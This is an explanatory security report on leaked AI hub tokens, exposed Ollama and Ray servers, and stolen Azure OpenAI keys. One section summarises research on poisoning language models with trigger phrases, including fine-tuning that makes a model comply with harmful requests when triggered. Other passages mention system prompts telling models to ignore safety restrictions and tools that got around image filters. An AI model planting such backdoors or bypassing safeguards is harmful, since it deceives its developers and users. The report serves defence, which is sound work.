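Token counts are also an imperfect measure of use because, as *Equinox* (2025) points out, the same number of tokens can require very different amounts of computing resources. For example, one 40,000-token conversation with Qwen3-8B occupies nearly 6 gigabytes of memory by the time it ends, while forty 1,000-token conversations held one after another never occupy more than 0.15 gigabytes. A scheduler that counts only tokens treats these two workloads alike, although the first is much more likely to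 crowd out other customers.

Operators can also add memory, which spares honest users these restrictions but may raise the prices they pay. Extra GPUs are expensive, so a cheaper option, available since vLLM 0.22, is to copy parts of the KV cache to the server's main memory or disk and load them back when needed. In the test by Ozeri and colleagues, main memory kept the server fast with up to 128 conversations, and with more than that, disk storage more than doubled the server's output. Copying the cache should make evictions less disruptive, but Wang and colleagues attacked an older version of vLLM, so their results don't show how much it would help against Fill and Squeeze.

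## Leaked tokens that open datasets and models

In June 2023, the security firm Wiz found a link in one of Microsoft's public code repositories that opened 38 terabytes of the company's internal files. Microsoft's AI researchers had posted the link so that people could download image-recognition models. The web address itself was an access token, so it worked for anyone who found it. Microsoft disabled the link within two days, and both companies described the case that September. Similar tokens control who can read or change models and datasets on hubs such as Hugging Face, and developers often publish those by accident too.

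### The Microsoft storage link

The page was on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and the models were in Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the same storage account held backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees.

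The account was private, so an administrator who checked its settings would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers had shared the models through a signed link, which Azure calls a shared access signature (SAS). The link specifies which files it covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. It also contains a signature, a string of characters calculated from those terms and the account's secret key. When someone opens the link, Azure repeats the calculation and, if the result matches, grants the specified access without asking for a password. Editing the expiry date invalidates the signature, and only someone with the key can calculate a new one.

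The researchers had configured the link to cover the whole storage account, although visitors needed only the published models. It let visitors overwrite and delete files as well as read them, and it was set to expire in October 2051.

The researchers' first link, from July 2020, expired as intended on 5 October 2021. A day later, they extended the expiry date by 30 years. The expiry had presumably broken the download page, and a 30-year link meant that nobody would have to fix the page again.

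Reading the files could have harmed Microsoft and its employees, and changing them could also have harmed the people who downloaded the models. The model files used pickle, a Python format that can hold commands as well as data, and those commands run when a program loads the file. An attacker could have replaced a model with a version that recognised images normally but also installed malicious software on every computer that loaded it. The victims would have had little reason to suspect this, since they were following the instructions on Microsoft's own page.

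There is no public evidence that anyone did this, or that anyone besides Wiz used the link. Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. That is a little surprising, because Wiz had found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups. Both employees had left the company, though, so the passwords may no longer have worked. It is also unclear how well Microsoft could have detected other visitors. Azure keeps detailed logs of how signed links are used only if the account's owner has turned logging on, and neither company said whether logging was on for this account.

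Azure also keeps no list of links of this type, because the user's browser creates them. An administrator can't look up which links exist, and can cancel one only by replacing the account's key, which disables every link signed with it. Microsoft's system for finding such links in its public code had detected this one, but the company wrongly recorded the finding as a false alarm.

Signed links caused at least one similar problem at Microsoft. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes links with excessive permissions that could have let attackers replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows. Again, the researchers reported no actual attack.

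### Working tokens in public code

Lanyado (2023) made an early count of exposed hub tokens in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, published by Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems. In November 2023, Lanyado searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for strings in the format of Hugging Face tokens. He then queried Hugging Face's servers to check whether each token worked, who owned it and what it allowed.

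Lanyado found 1,681 working tokens. Of these, 655 gave write as well as read access, and 77 of those gave write access to organisations' accounts, including the ones behind well-known families of open models: Meta's Llama, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia. To demonstrate this access, he created an empty project called "test" in Meta's account. He also had write access to 14 datasets, which people were downloading tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month.

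Lanyado told the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens the same day. He did not report any sign that someone else had used the tokens first.

He also found that a type of token that Hugging Face had declared obsolete could still download private models. Hugging Face had blocked these tokens in the software that runs on users' computers, but its servers still accepted them. Hugging Face fixed this after he reported it.

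### The Hugging Face incident of 2024

Hugging Face runs small applications, called Spaces, on its machines. These often need secrets, such as a key for a paid language model. Developers can store the secrets in the application's settings, and Hugging Face passes them to the program when it starts. This keeps the secrets out of the public code but puts many developers' secrets in one place.

In May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to this system and said it suspected that someone had accessed some of the stored secrets (*Space secrets leak disclosure*, 2024). This is more serious than the cases that Wiz and Lanyado found, because an intruder actually got in. But Hugging Face did not say how many secrets were affected or whether anyone had used them. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) likewise caution that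 the notice does not show that the intruder copied or abused every secret.

Hugging Face revoked a number of its own tokens that were among the secrets. It could not revoke keys for other companies' services, so it advised users to replace those themselves. It also removed organisation-wide tokens, which had made it harder to trace an action to a person. New tokens were already "fine-grained" by default, meaning that users can limit them to particular tasks.

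### A million applications

For *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), Gu, Pu and colleagues looked for leaked secrets in 972,546 public applications that they collected between September 2024 and December 2025. About 97% of the applications came from Hugging Face, and the rest from two other hubs, Replicate and ModelScope. The researchers work at Tsinghua University and Qi An Xin, the security company whose XLab studied the attacks on DeepSeek.

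For each application, they downloaded the source code if the hub published it, and the container image if there was one. A container image packages a program with the files, settings and other software it needs to run. They then used a scanner to search the files for strings that looked like tokens, and a second tool to follow each stored secret through the program's code and check whether the program might write it to a log.

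Researchers found that 132,853 applications on Hugging Face used 253,755 stored secrets. The developers had stored them in the settings, as Hugging Face recommends, so these are not leaks. But the figure shows how much an intruder could gain by breaking into Hugging Face's store of secrets.

The scanner found far fewer leaks, with 3,418 different tokens written directly into the files of 4,846 applications, or about one in 200.

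| Where the tokens were | Hub | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Hugging Face | 2,934 |
| Source code | ModelScope | 197 |
| Container images | Hugging Face | 357 |
| Container images | Replicate | 393 |

The rows add up to more than 3,418, evidently because some tokens appeared in more than one place.

In the simplest kind of leak, a developer types a key into a program's source code to test the program, then publishes the code without removing the key. Hugging Face scans for such keys, but its scanner had missed the leaked ones or users had ignored its warnings. Some developers had copied one key into several applications.

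Container images are harder to check because developers usually build them on someone else's image and inherit its contents. One of Replicate's official applications contained a token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account. The same token was also in the images of 76 other applications.

Logs can leak secrets even if the developer has stored those secrets correctly. For example, a program may print its settings, including a secret key, when it starts. On Hugging Face, any user could read the logs of any public application, although the website showed the logs button only to the developer. Hugging Face masked its own tokens in the logs but not those of other companies.

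The tool flagged 936 applications on Hugging Face for possible leaks of this kind. Gu and colleagues checked 500 of them by hand and confirmed 94. If the others were similar, about 176 of the 936 leaked a secret, but the paper lists "936 credential leaks" among its contributions. Many of the false alarms came from applications that printed only the first few characters of a key, or printed the key only when a request failed.

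Applications can also expose their users' own keys, because some ask for an OpenAI key and write whatever the user types to the log. Gu and colleagues estimated from the names and labels of input fields that 138 applications logged such credentials.

The study also found 27 applications with backdoors, hidden functions that let an outsider run commands. These are evidence of malicious activity on the hubs, but the study did not connect them to leaked tokens.

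Gu and colleagues did not report how many of the 3,418 tokens still worked. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) counted only working credentials and found 221,303 in 6,003 datasets. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, which sells secret-scanning software, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face. The number is probably so high because many training datasets consist of code and web pages copied from elsewhere, along with any keys they contained. If so, the person who published the dataset usually doesn't own the keys and can't cancel them.

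### What a write token permits

A thief with a read token can copy private models and data, and one with a write token can change files that other people download. The thief could put malicious commands into a model file, as someone could have done with Microsoft's link. Altering the model's weights would be harder to detect, because a virus scanner would find nothing wrong with a file that contains only numbers.

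Hugging Face keeps a history of changes, so a maintainer who checked it would see that a file was new. But the change would appear under the token owner's name, and many programs simply download the latest version.

A thief could also alter training data, which is known as data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much poisoned data this takes. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish when given the phrase and write normally otherwise.

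With 250 documents, the attack worked on models of every size. With 100, it failed on all of them. Larger models train on more text, so the same 250 documents made up an ever smaller share of the data:

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
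| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Here, the success of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Another of their experiments is closer to how people use datasets from a hub. The researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests, but the training data included examples of it complying with such requests when they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

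The results have important limits. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The backdoors were also simple, and producing gibberish is probably much easier to learn than inserting subtle security flaws into code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

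In its summary of the study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a developer's training data, not the number of documents needed. A stolen write token for a dataset the developer already uses would remove much of that difficulty. The thief could add thousands of documents as easily as 250, but a small change is harder to notice.

Suppose a thief alters 250 documents in a dataset of ten million, or one in 40,000. A developer who reads 1,000 documents at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the altered ones. Comparing the dataset with an earlier copy would reveal all 250, but only if someone thinks to do it. If the alterations are crude gibberish, the quality filters that many developers apply before training might also catch them.

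There is no confirmed case of someone using a leaked hub token to poison a popular dataset or model. In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face and took credentials from the company itself, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Successful tampering might go unnoticed, so the lack of evidence does not rule it out.

### Making a leaked token less useful

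Least privilege, which means giving each token only the access it needs, would have prevented most of the harm these tokens made possible. A server that only downloads a model needs only read access to that model. If a token with only that access leaks, the thief can copy the model but can't change it or reach the owner's other projects. Wiz also recommends a separate storage account for files that a company shares with outsiders. With one, Microsoft's link would have exposed no private files, although visitors could still have overwritten the models.

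Setting tokens to expire quickly limits how long a thief can use them. Microsoft recommends that signed links expire within an hour. This is practical for a program that can request a new link whenever it needs one, but a link on a public download page has to work for years. Files meant for everyone are safer if anyone can read them without a token and only the maintainers can change them.

Companies can also scan public code for tokens and cancel them automatically, as GitHub does with several kinds of its own tokens. This works much better than asking developers to delete a leaked token, because a cancelled token is harmless even if copies of it remain. But only the issuer can cancel a token, so a company that finds somebody else's has to notify the issuer or the owner and wait.

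Automatic cancellation also requires accurate detection, because cancelling the wrong key can stop a working service. Most scanners look for strings that match a known pattern or seem random, but many harmless strings also fit that description. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark in which 761 such patterns had produced 97,479 candidates. Only 15,084 were real secrets, so about 85% were false alarms.

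The researchers then gave a language model, GPT-4o, each candidate together with the surrounding code, which often shows whether a key is only a placeholder. After seeing a few examples, the model found 95% of the real secrets, and 93% of the strings it flagged were real. However, half of the strings in this test were secrets, and with the benchmark's original mix, the same error rates would make about 28% of the alarms false. That would be a great improvement, but still too many false alarms to cancel tokens automatically without a further check. Companies that issue tokens can avoid most of this problem because they can look up whether a string is one of theirs.

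Another approach is to keep the key away from the program. The program asks for a service by name, and a separate, trusted component adds the key to the request on its way out. The program can't print the key in a log because it never has it. Kenney and colleagues tested a product of this kind, made by their own company, Corvic. All 16 of their security checks succeeded, but the test was small. They acknowledge that this approach does not narrow the key's permissions, so a hijacked program could still use the service to do damage.

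Signed files would protect people who download models and datasets. The publisher calculates a signature from the file's contents with a private key that is not stored on the hub, and anyone who downloads the file can use the signature to check that nobody has changed it. A thief with a write token could replace the file but could not produce a valid signature for the new one.

A signature helps only if people check it and the publisher keeps the private key safe. The tokens Gu and colleagues found included 662 private keys for RSA, a system used for signatures and encryption. A signature also can't show that a dataset was clean when the publisher signed it. People who can't rely on signatures can instead set their programs to download a specific version they have checked, so later changes don't reach them automatically.

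### Why leaks persist

Developers are leaking more secrets every year. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding them, counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, an increase of 34%. The increase may have been only 21%, based on the count of 23,770,171 that the company originally published for 2024 and that Kenney and colleagues quote. GitGuardian may have recounted 2024 with newer detectors. Its counts also include secrets that no longer worked.

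Individual developers don't seem to have become much more careless. The number of people publishing code on GitHub rose by 33% in the same year, so leaks per person stayed about the same or fell. More than half of those active in 2025 were publishing there for the first time.

SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that GitGuardian found 81% more leaked secrets for AI services than the year before, and that code changes written with an AI assistant were twice as likely to contain a secret. The assistants may not be the cause, because beginners may use them more and also make more mistakes. Thieves want keys for AI services because they can sell access to the models.

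Many leaked secrets also keep working for years. GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. It blames this mostly on companies having no routine procedure for dealing with a leak.

Replacing a key can be a lot of work. Someone has to find its owner and every program that uses it, create a new key, update the programs and only then cancel the old one. Any program they miss stops working. Leaving the old key alone causes no visible problem, at least until someone misuses it.

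Deleting a key from a public page is much easier than cancelling it, but the key still works, and copies can remain in the project's history, in other people's duplicates and in container images built from the project. A developer may not realise this and think that deletion solves the problem. Rahman and colleagues describe secrets that stayed valid even after their owners had deleted the whole project or made it private. The owners then had no public page to remind them to cancel the key.

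## Model servers and training clusters open to the internet

Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in login, and researchers have found many thousands of copies that accept requests from anyone on the internet. Ray, which spreads AI training and other heavy computing over many machines, had no login either until November 2025, and criminals have used open Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency. The developers of both programs argued that the people who install them should secure them.

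### How a private program ends up answering strangers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. Suppose the travel agency stops paying for a hosted model and installs Ollama on a rented server. The agency's email program runs on an office computer, so it can't reach the model. The quickest solution is to change one setting so that Ollama listens on all of the server's network addresses. The email program can then get its summaries, but a rented server usually has a public address, so strangers can send prompts too unless a firewall blocks them.

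The same change is less risky at home, where the router usually blocks connections from outside. The model is exposed only if the owner also lets those connections through, perhaps to use it from a phone while travelling.

Sources disagree about whether Ollama listens on every network address by default. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security company's warning about a flaw in the program, says it does. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys, says it does not, as does MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the same flaw. These two are right about an ordinary installation. Cyera may have meant the container version, which listens on every address inside its container.

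Users have asked Ollama to add a login since October 2023, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) by LeakIX, a service that searches for exposed servers. In September 2024 a volunteer submitted working code for one, but an Ollama founder turned it down and recommended a proxy that checks a password or key before passing on a request. Later that year he explained that organisations want different kinds of login and that existing proxies already provide them.

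A proxy works, but the travel agency would have to know it needs one, and LeakIX found that Ollama gives no warning when someone opens it to other machines.

### Counting the open servers

Published counts of exposed systems range from about 1,100 to more than 320,000. Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, an index of devices on the internet, for 15 programs for running or building on language models. Cisco searched a similar index, Shodan, for Ollama alone. Seven months later, insecurestack repeated that search in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. SentinelLABS and LeakIX relied on internet scans. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr started from about two million hosts, many with names that suggested AI, and tested the Ollama servers among them for the security company Intruder.

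| Source | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA index | 320,102 services, including 155,423 running Ollama |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan index | 1,139 Ollama servers |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | 293 days of scans | 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Continuous scans | 12,269 Ollama servers without a login |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan index | Over 25,000 Ollama servers |
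| Cyera | May 2026 | Not stated | About 300,000 Ollama servers |
| Marr | After September 2025 | Host names | About 5,200 Ollama servers, of which 1,652 answered a prompt |

Only Hou's total includes programs other than Ollama, and most servers running those programs don't respond to requests without a login. The researchers sent such requests to a sample of servers for each program. Of the Ollama servers, 80% responded, compared with 14% of those running Jupyter Notebook (a tool for writing code), 3% for vLLM and 0.5% for Open WebUI (a chat interface). If the samples are representative, about 133,000 of the 320,102 services would respond without a login, and 94% of those would be Ollama. This estimate excludes two programs that the researchers couldn't test in the same way.

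The total also counts services, not machines. In one case, 6,206 of them shared a domain name and just two network addresses.

SentinelLABS's total of 175,108 includes every address where it saw Ollama during 293 days, even if the server was gone the next day. Of these addresses, 36% appeared only once. Some may have been short experiments, and others may have been the same home computer with a new address. About 23,000 addresses (13%) appeared more than 100 times. That is close to the number in Shodan's index in April 2026, and is probably a better estimate than the total of how many servers are open on an ordinary day.

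Each index also covers a different part of the internet. China accounted for a little over 30% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, but for 22.5% of Cisco's and 14% of LeakIX's. Cisco acknowledged that it could find only servers that Shodan had listed and correctly identified. It must have missed most Ollama servers, because Hou and colleagues had counted 136 times as many in FOFA five months earlier. The jump from 1,139 to over 25,000 in Shodan is therefore weak evidence of growth. Insecurestack thinks better indexing explains only part of the increase, but FOFA's earlier count suggests that better indexing could explain nearly all of it.

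Cyera's figure of 300,000 is almost twice the next-highest for Ollama. Without knowing how Cyera counted, readers can't tell whether the higher figure reflects growth, a long counting period or a looser definition of an open server.

### Reachable and usable

In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 281.9 million devices, mainly routers and gateways, for language models and confirmed one Ollama server. They first checked whether an address accepted a connection. Since a computer can do that without running a language model, they also checked whether its reply looked like that of a known AI program and whether it could supply details of a model. They warn against concluding that open servers are rare, because people seldom run language models on routers.

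Even a real Ollama server may have no model installed, or may be too slow to load one. In Cisco's test, 18.8% of the servers answered a prompt. Marr got an answer from 31%, and 57% responded when Hou and colleagues requested text. The samples differ too much to show a trend, though Marr presents the increase over Cisco's result as a sign that things are getting worse. For example, a server with its own host name is more likely to be in regular use than one picked from Shodan.

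Between about 5,000 and 89,000 Ollama servers would generate text for an unauthenticated user, depending on the total number of servers and the share assumed to respond. The lower figure applies Cisco's rate to the 25,000 servers in Shodan, and the higher one applies Hou's rate to the 155,423 in FOFA.

Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that security researchers run to imitate an unprotected service and record who connects. In January 2026, *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reported that honeypot logs contained many requests meant for language models, all asking the question in the title. Stevens concluded that the senders were looking for open models to use. The counts therefore probably include some servers that nobody can misuse, but strangers do search for the real ones.

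### What a stranger can do

The simplest abuse is to use the hardware. A spammer can have someone else's computer write thousands of messages while the owner pays for the electricity or the cloud server. The spammer can also sell the access to others. Owners can lose more if their server passes prompts to a paid service. Marr found 518 models that were actually connections to well-known commercial models, so strangers' prompts could add to the owners' bills for those services.

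Ollama also accepts commands to manage models. Hou and colleagues tested which functions responded without a login on 384 servers.

| Function | Share of servers that responded |
|---|---|
| List the installed models | 75% |
| Download another model to the server | 67% |
| Generate text | 57% |
| Send a model to another server | 54% |
| Delete a model | 28% |
| Show a model's details | 9% |

Hou and colleagues take the low rates for deletion as a sign that some operators have restricted the more dangerous functions, but the test itself may be a better explanation. Only 2% of the servers revealed their version number, although it is harmless and Ollama normally gives it to anyone. A request for a model's details also fails if it names a model the server doesn't have. Even when a server did respond, that doesn't prove it would have carried out a real deletion.

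Copying a public model does the owner no harm, since anyone can download it. But LeakIX also found models that companies had trained further on their own data, which may have taken months. Deleting one of these could do more harm than copying it if the company had no backup.

A model's details can include its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), which may reveal how a company's product works. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard prompts that told the model to ignore its safety restrictions. These hosts would be useful to a stranger who wanted harmful content.

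### Attached tools

Some models have tools that let them search a company's documents or run code, and a stranger who can prompt such a model may be able to use those tools. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious danger and reports that 48% of the hosts it observed advertised support for tools.

That percentage probably overstates the danger. Support for tools means the model can write a correctly formatted request to use a tool. With Ollama, the program that sent the prompt normally carries out the request. If a stranger asks the travel agency's model to delete a file, the model's request goes back to the stranger's own program, and nothing happens on the agency's server. The danger exists only where the operator has connected tools on the server, and the scan couldn't measure how often operators had done this.

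Marr's study has clearer examples from Flowise, a program for building AI agents. Of more than 2,650 Flowise servers on the internet, 92 let strangers into the agents' settings. One offered tools for writing files and running code. Another stored many credentials. Flowise hid the credentials themselves, but Marr points out that an intruder could still have used them through the agent's tools.

### A flaw that leaked a server's memory

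Ollama doesn't store conversations, so someone who finds an open server can't simply look up what its owner has asked. A flaw that Cyera discovered in early 2026 removed that protection. It is listed as CVE-2026-7482 in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws and has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

The flaw was in how Ollama converted model files from one number format to another. Ollama relied on a file's stated data size without checking it. If the stated size was too large, the program read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory. It then saved everything it had read as a new model, which an attacker could make the server send elsewhere.

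According to MITRE, the leaked memory could include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Cyera considered the risk greatest for companies whose employees share one Ollama server. An intruder on the company's network or a dishonest employee could reach that server even if it isn't open to the internet.

The public learned of the flaw long after the fix was available. The dates come mainly from the timeline in Cyera's technical report.

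| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 25 February | Ollama acknowledges it and publishes a fix |
| 26 February | Cyera warns that users won't know the update is urgent unless Ollama labels it as a security fix |
| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE for a CVE number |
| 28 April | Another organisation, Echo, assigns the number |
| 4 May | The official record appears |

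For 68 days, an attacker could have found the flaw by studying the changes to Ollama's public code, while most users had no special reason to update. Ollama had left the researchers to apply for the CVE number themselves. MITRE had still not resolved their request eight weeks later, when the researchers turned to Echo.

When the record appeared, CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Attacks could easily have gone unnoticed, because Ollama doesn't log requests by default. Cyera therefore advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to replace every key that might have been in its memory.

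Requiring a login would have stopped strangers from reaching the flaw, though the flaw would have remained. LeakIX had argued in February, before the flaw became public, that without a login, anyone on the internet can exploit every new flaw in Ollama. Updates protect only the servers whose operators install them, and about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers LeakIX found still had a flaw from 2024 that let an attacker take over the machine.

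### Ray and the missing login

An open Ray cluster is more dangerous than an open Ollama server because Ray is designed to run programs that users submit. A researcher submits a training program, and Ray divides the work among the machines in the cluster. If the cluster doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach the part of Ray that accepts these programs can run their own, read the training data and look for stored keys.

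Both sides agree on this but disagree about whether it counts as a flaw. Anyscale, which develops Ray, regarded the missing login as a design choice because Ray was meant for networks in which everyone is trusted. Ray's documentation stated that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". The vLLM developers make a similar assumption about traffic between the machines in a cluster.

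The security company Oligo considers the missing login a vulnerability, as do the organisations behind several public databases of flaws, which list it as CVE-2023-48022. Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) explains that, because of the dispute, a company that found the flaw in its systems had no corrected version to install and had to check its network settings instead.

### Two waves of attacks on Ray

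In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting Ray's missing login since late 2023 to mine cryptocurrency on the clusters and steal keys and data. Oligo called it the first known campaign against AI workloads. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers had broken into thousands of servers, and that only a few thousand were exposed at the time. If both statements are right, the attackers had broken into a large share of all exposed Ray servers.

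In November 2025, Oligo found another group, which called itself IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024. Its programs used Ray's normal scheduling functions to copy themselves to every machine in a cluster. They used only about 60% of the processors, so that the owner's work was less likely to slow down and raise suspicion. On at least one cluster of Nvidia A100 GPUs, Ray's control panel showed no GPU use even though a hidden program was using the GPUs' memory.

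Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting an A100 at three to four dollars an hour. At that price, a thief who took over eight of them would use $576 to $768 of computing a day. The owner could also lose work, because several criminal groups were competing for the same machines and sometimes shut down legitimate programs along with each other's. Oligo warned that the attackers could also use the clusters for DDoS attacks.

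Efforts to stop the group had little lasting effect. It kept its programs on GitLab, a code-sharing site, until GitLab removed them on 5 November after a report from Oligo. By 10 November the group had moved to GitHub. When its page there disappeared on 17 November, it set up a new one the same day.

Oligo's figure of more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, which comes from Shodan, needs the same caution as the counts for Ollama. It counts exposed servers, not victims, and Oligo says some of them are honeypots. Hou and colleagues found only 365 servers in April 2025, but they searched for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests with a trained model, so their figure doesn't contradict Oligo's.

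### A trusted network with a browser in it

A separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let attackers reach Ray even if nobody had exposed it to the internet. Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where it accepts requests only from the same machine. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page or advertisement could use the browser on that machine to pass commands to Ray. Ray had a check meant to block requests from browsers, but attackers could get around it in Firefox and Safari.

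Anyscale fixed the flaw in version 2.52, released on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use. US federal agencies had until 20 August to install the fix or stop using the software, as reported in The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

This flaw is a strong argument against relying on a trusted network alone. The laptop's owner could have followed Anyscale's network advice and still been vulnerable. Saglam writes that a login would have stopped the attack, because a malicious page can't read or guess the secret that Ray would require.

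### What Ray offers now

Version 2.52 also added an optional login that requires every user and every machine in the cluster to have an access token. It was off by default, and one day after the release, GitHub's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) listed that setting as a separate vulnerability. In August 2026 the login was still optional, though Saglam wrote that Anyscale was working to make it the default.

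According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on for clusters on a single machine, although someone who starts one by hand without a token gets only a warning. Version 2.61 extends the login to all clusters. According to that version's documentation, Ray refuses to start without a token unless the operator has switched the login off.

All users share the same token, so a person who only needs to check on a job can also run any program on the cluster. The token never expires, and the operator has to restart the cluster and give everyone a new token to replace it. Ray also sends the token unencrypted unless the operator sets up encryption, so someone who can monitor the network could copy it. Anyscale therefore still tells users to keep Ray on a closed network.

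Companies that build products on Ray can add their own protection. Red Hat, which sells an AI platform, notes that Ray's documentation makes developers or platform providers responsible for security. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's platform isolates Ray clusters and requires a login by default.

### Who should be responsible

Some critics understate the case for shipping Ollama without a password. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so most exposed servers are open because somebody changed a setting. A person who runs a model on a laptop gains little from a password, and a company with its own login system would rather connect Ollama to that than manage another set of keys.

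LeakIX agrees that proxies work but says developers "have to assume users will mess up deployments". Many people who run Ollama are researchers or hobbyists who follow a short guide, change the setting because they need access from another machine, and do nothing further. Experts make such mistakes too, as when DeepSeek left a database open to the internet.

The history of database software supports LeakIX's view. MongoDB once accepted connections from anywhere without a password by default, and in January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. Its developers later changed the defaults. Elasticsearch, another database program, has had security turned on by default since version 8.0, a change that also followed a series of break-ins. Anyscale has now followed the same path with Ray.

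Since 2016, Redis, a program that keeps data in memory, has refused connections from other machines unless the operator explicitly configures it to accept them. A similar approach would suit Ollama well. If it asked for a password when someone opened it to the network, people who use it on one computer would notice no difference. LeakIX estimates that a basic key check would take about 20 lines of code. The check would not protect old versions that nobody updates, and operators could still switch it off, but they would then be leaving the server open deliberately.

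Another reply to the critics, that many of the exposed machines are home computers with small models, is partly supported by the evidence. SentinelLABS traced 56% of its hosts to telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Under another classification, telecom and residential connections made up 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. LeakIX writes that the 12,269 servers it found are not hobbyists' home machines, but the four hosting companies it names account for only a third of them.

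Most of the models in the SentinelLABS study were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and most models were compressed to fit on ordinary hardware. They are of little use for difficult work but good enough to write spam. The home computers also tended to run their models only some of the time. An attacker who wants reliable computing power would prefer the roughly 5,000 hosts that combined advanced functions with an average availability of 87%.

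The counts therefore exaggerate how much computing power and valuable data is open to strangers. But the large number of home users is a poor reason to leave security to operators, because home users are the least likely to know what a proxy is. They are also hard to warn, because a researcher who finds an open model on a home connection usually cannot find out whose it is, whereas a cloud company can contact its customer or shut down the server.

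## The Storm-2139 case and the trade in stolen AI keys

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that allegedly stole API keys from Azure OpenAI Service customers and used them to sell other people access to the service, which runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024, sued ten unidentified people that December and named four defendants in February 2025. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, which means using someone else's AI model without permission. Brucato (2024) introduced the term in *LLMjacking*, a report for the security company Sysdig. The trade has continued since the lawsuit, and sellers now also exploit servers that require no key.

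### The people Microsoft sued

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides Storm-2139 into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several prices, and users made images with it. Microsoft places the four named defendants in Iran (alias Fiz), the UK (Drago), Hong Kong (cg-dot) and Vietnam (Asakuri).

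The roles seem to have overlapped. Microsoft's announcement lists Fiz as a provider, but Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated the same day, alleges that Fiz also controlled the source code of the group's image program.

The complaint also describes seven users whom Microsoft had not yet named. Four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without their consent, and the group's tools helped them get around Microsoft's filters against such images. The other three, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules and may only have wanted a cheap image generator.

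Microsoft traced two more people, one to Illinois and one to Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, though it can bring them again.

### From a leaked key to a paying customer

The trade often begins with a key that a developer has published by accident, which happens millions of times a year. An Azure key is a random string of 52 letters and digits, too long to guess, so thieves run programs that search public code for keys. Suppose the travel agency's developer publishes the email program with the key still inside. A thief's program finds the key and sends the model a short test request. If a reply comes back, the key works, and the test has cost the agency a fraction of a cent.

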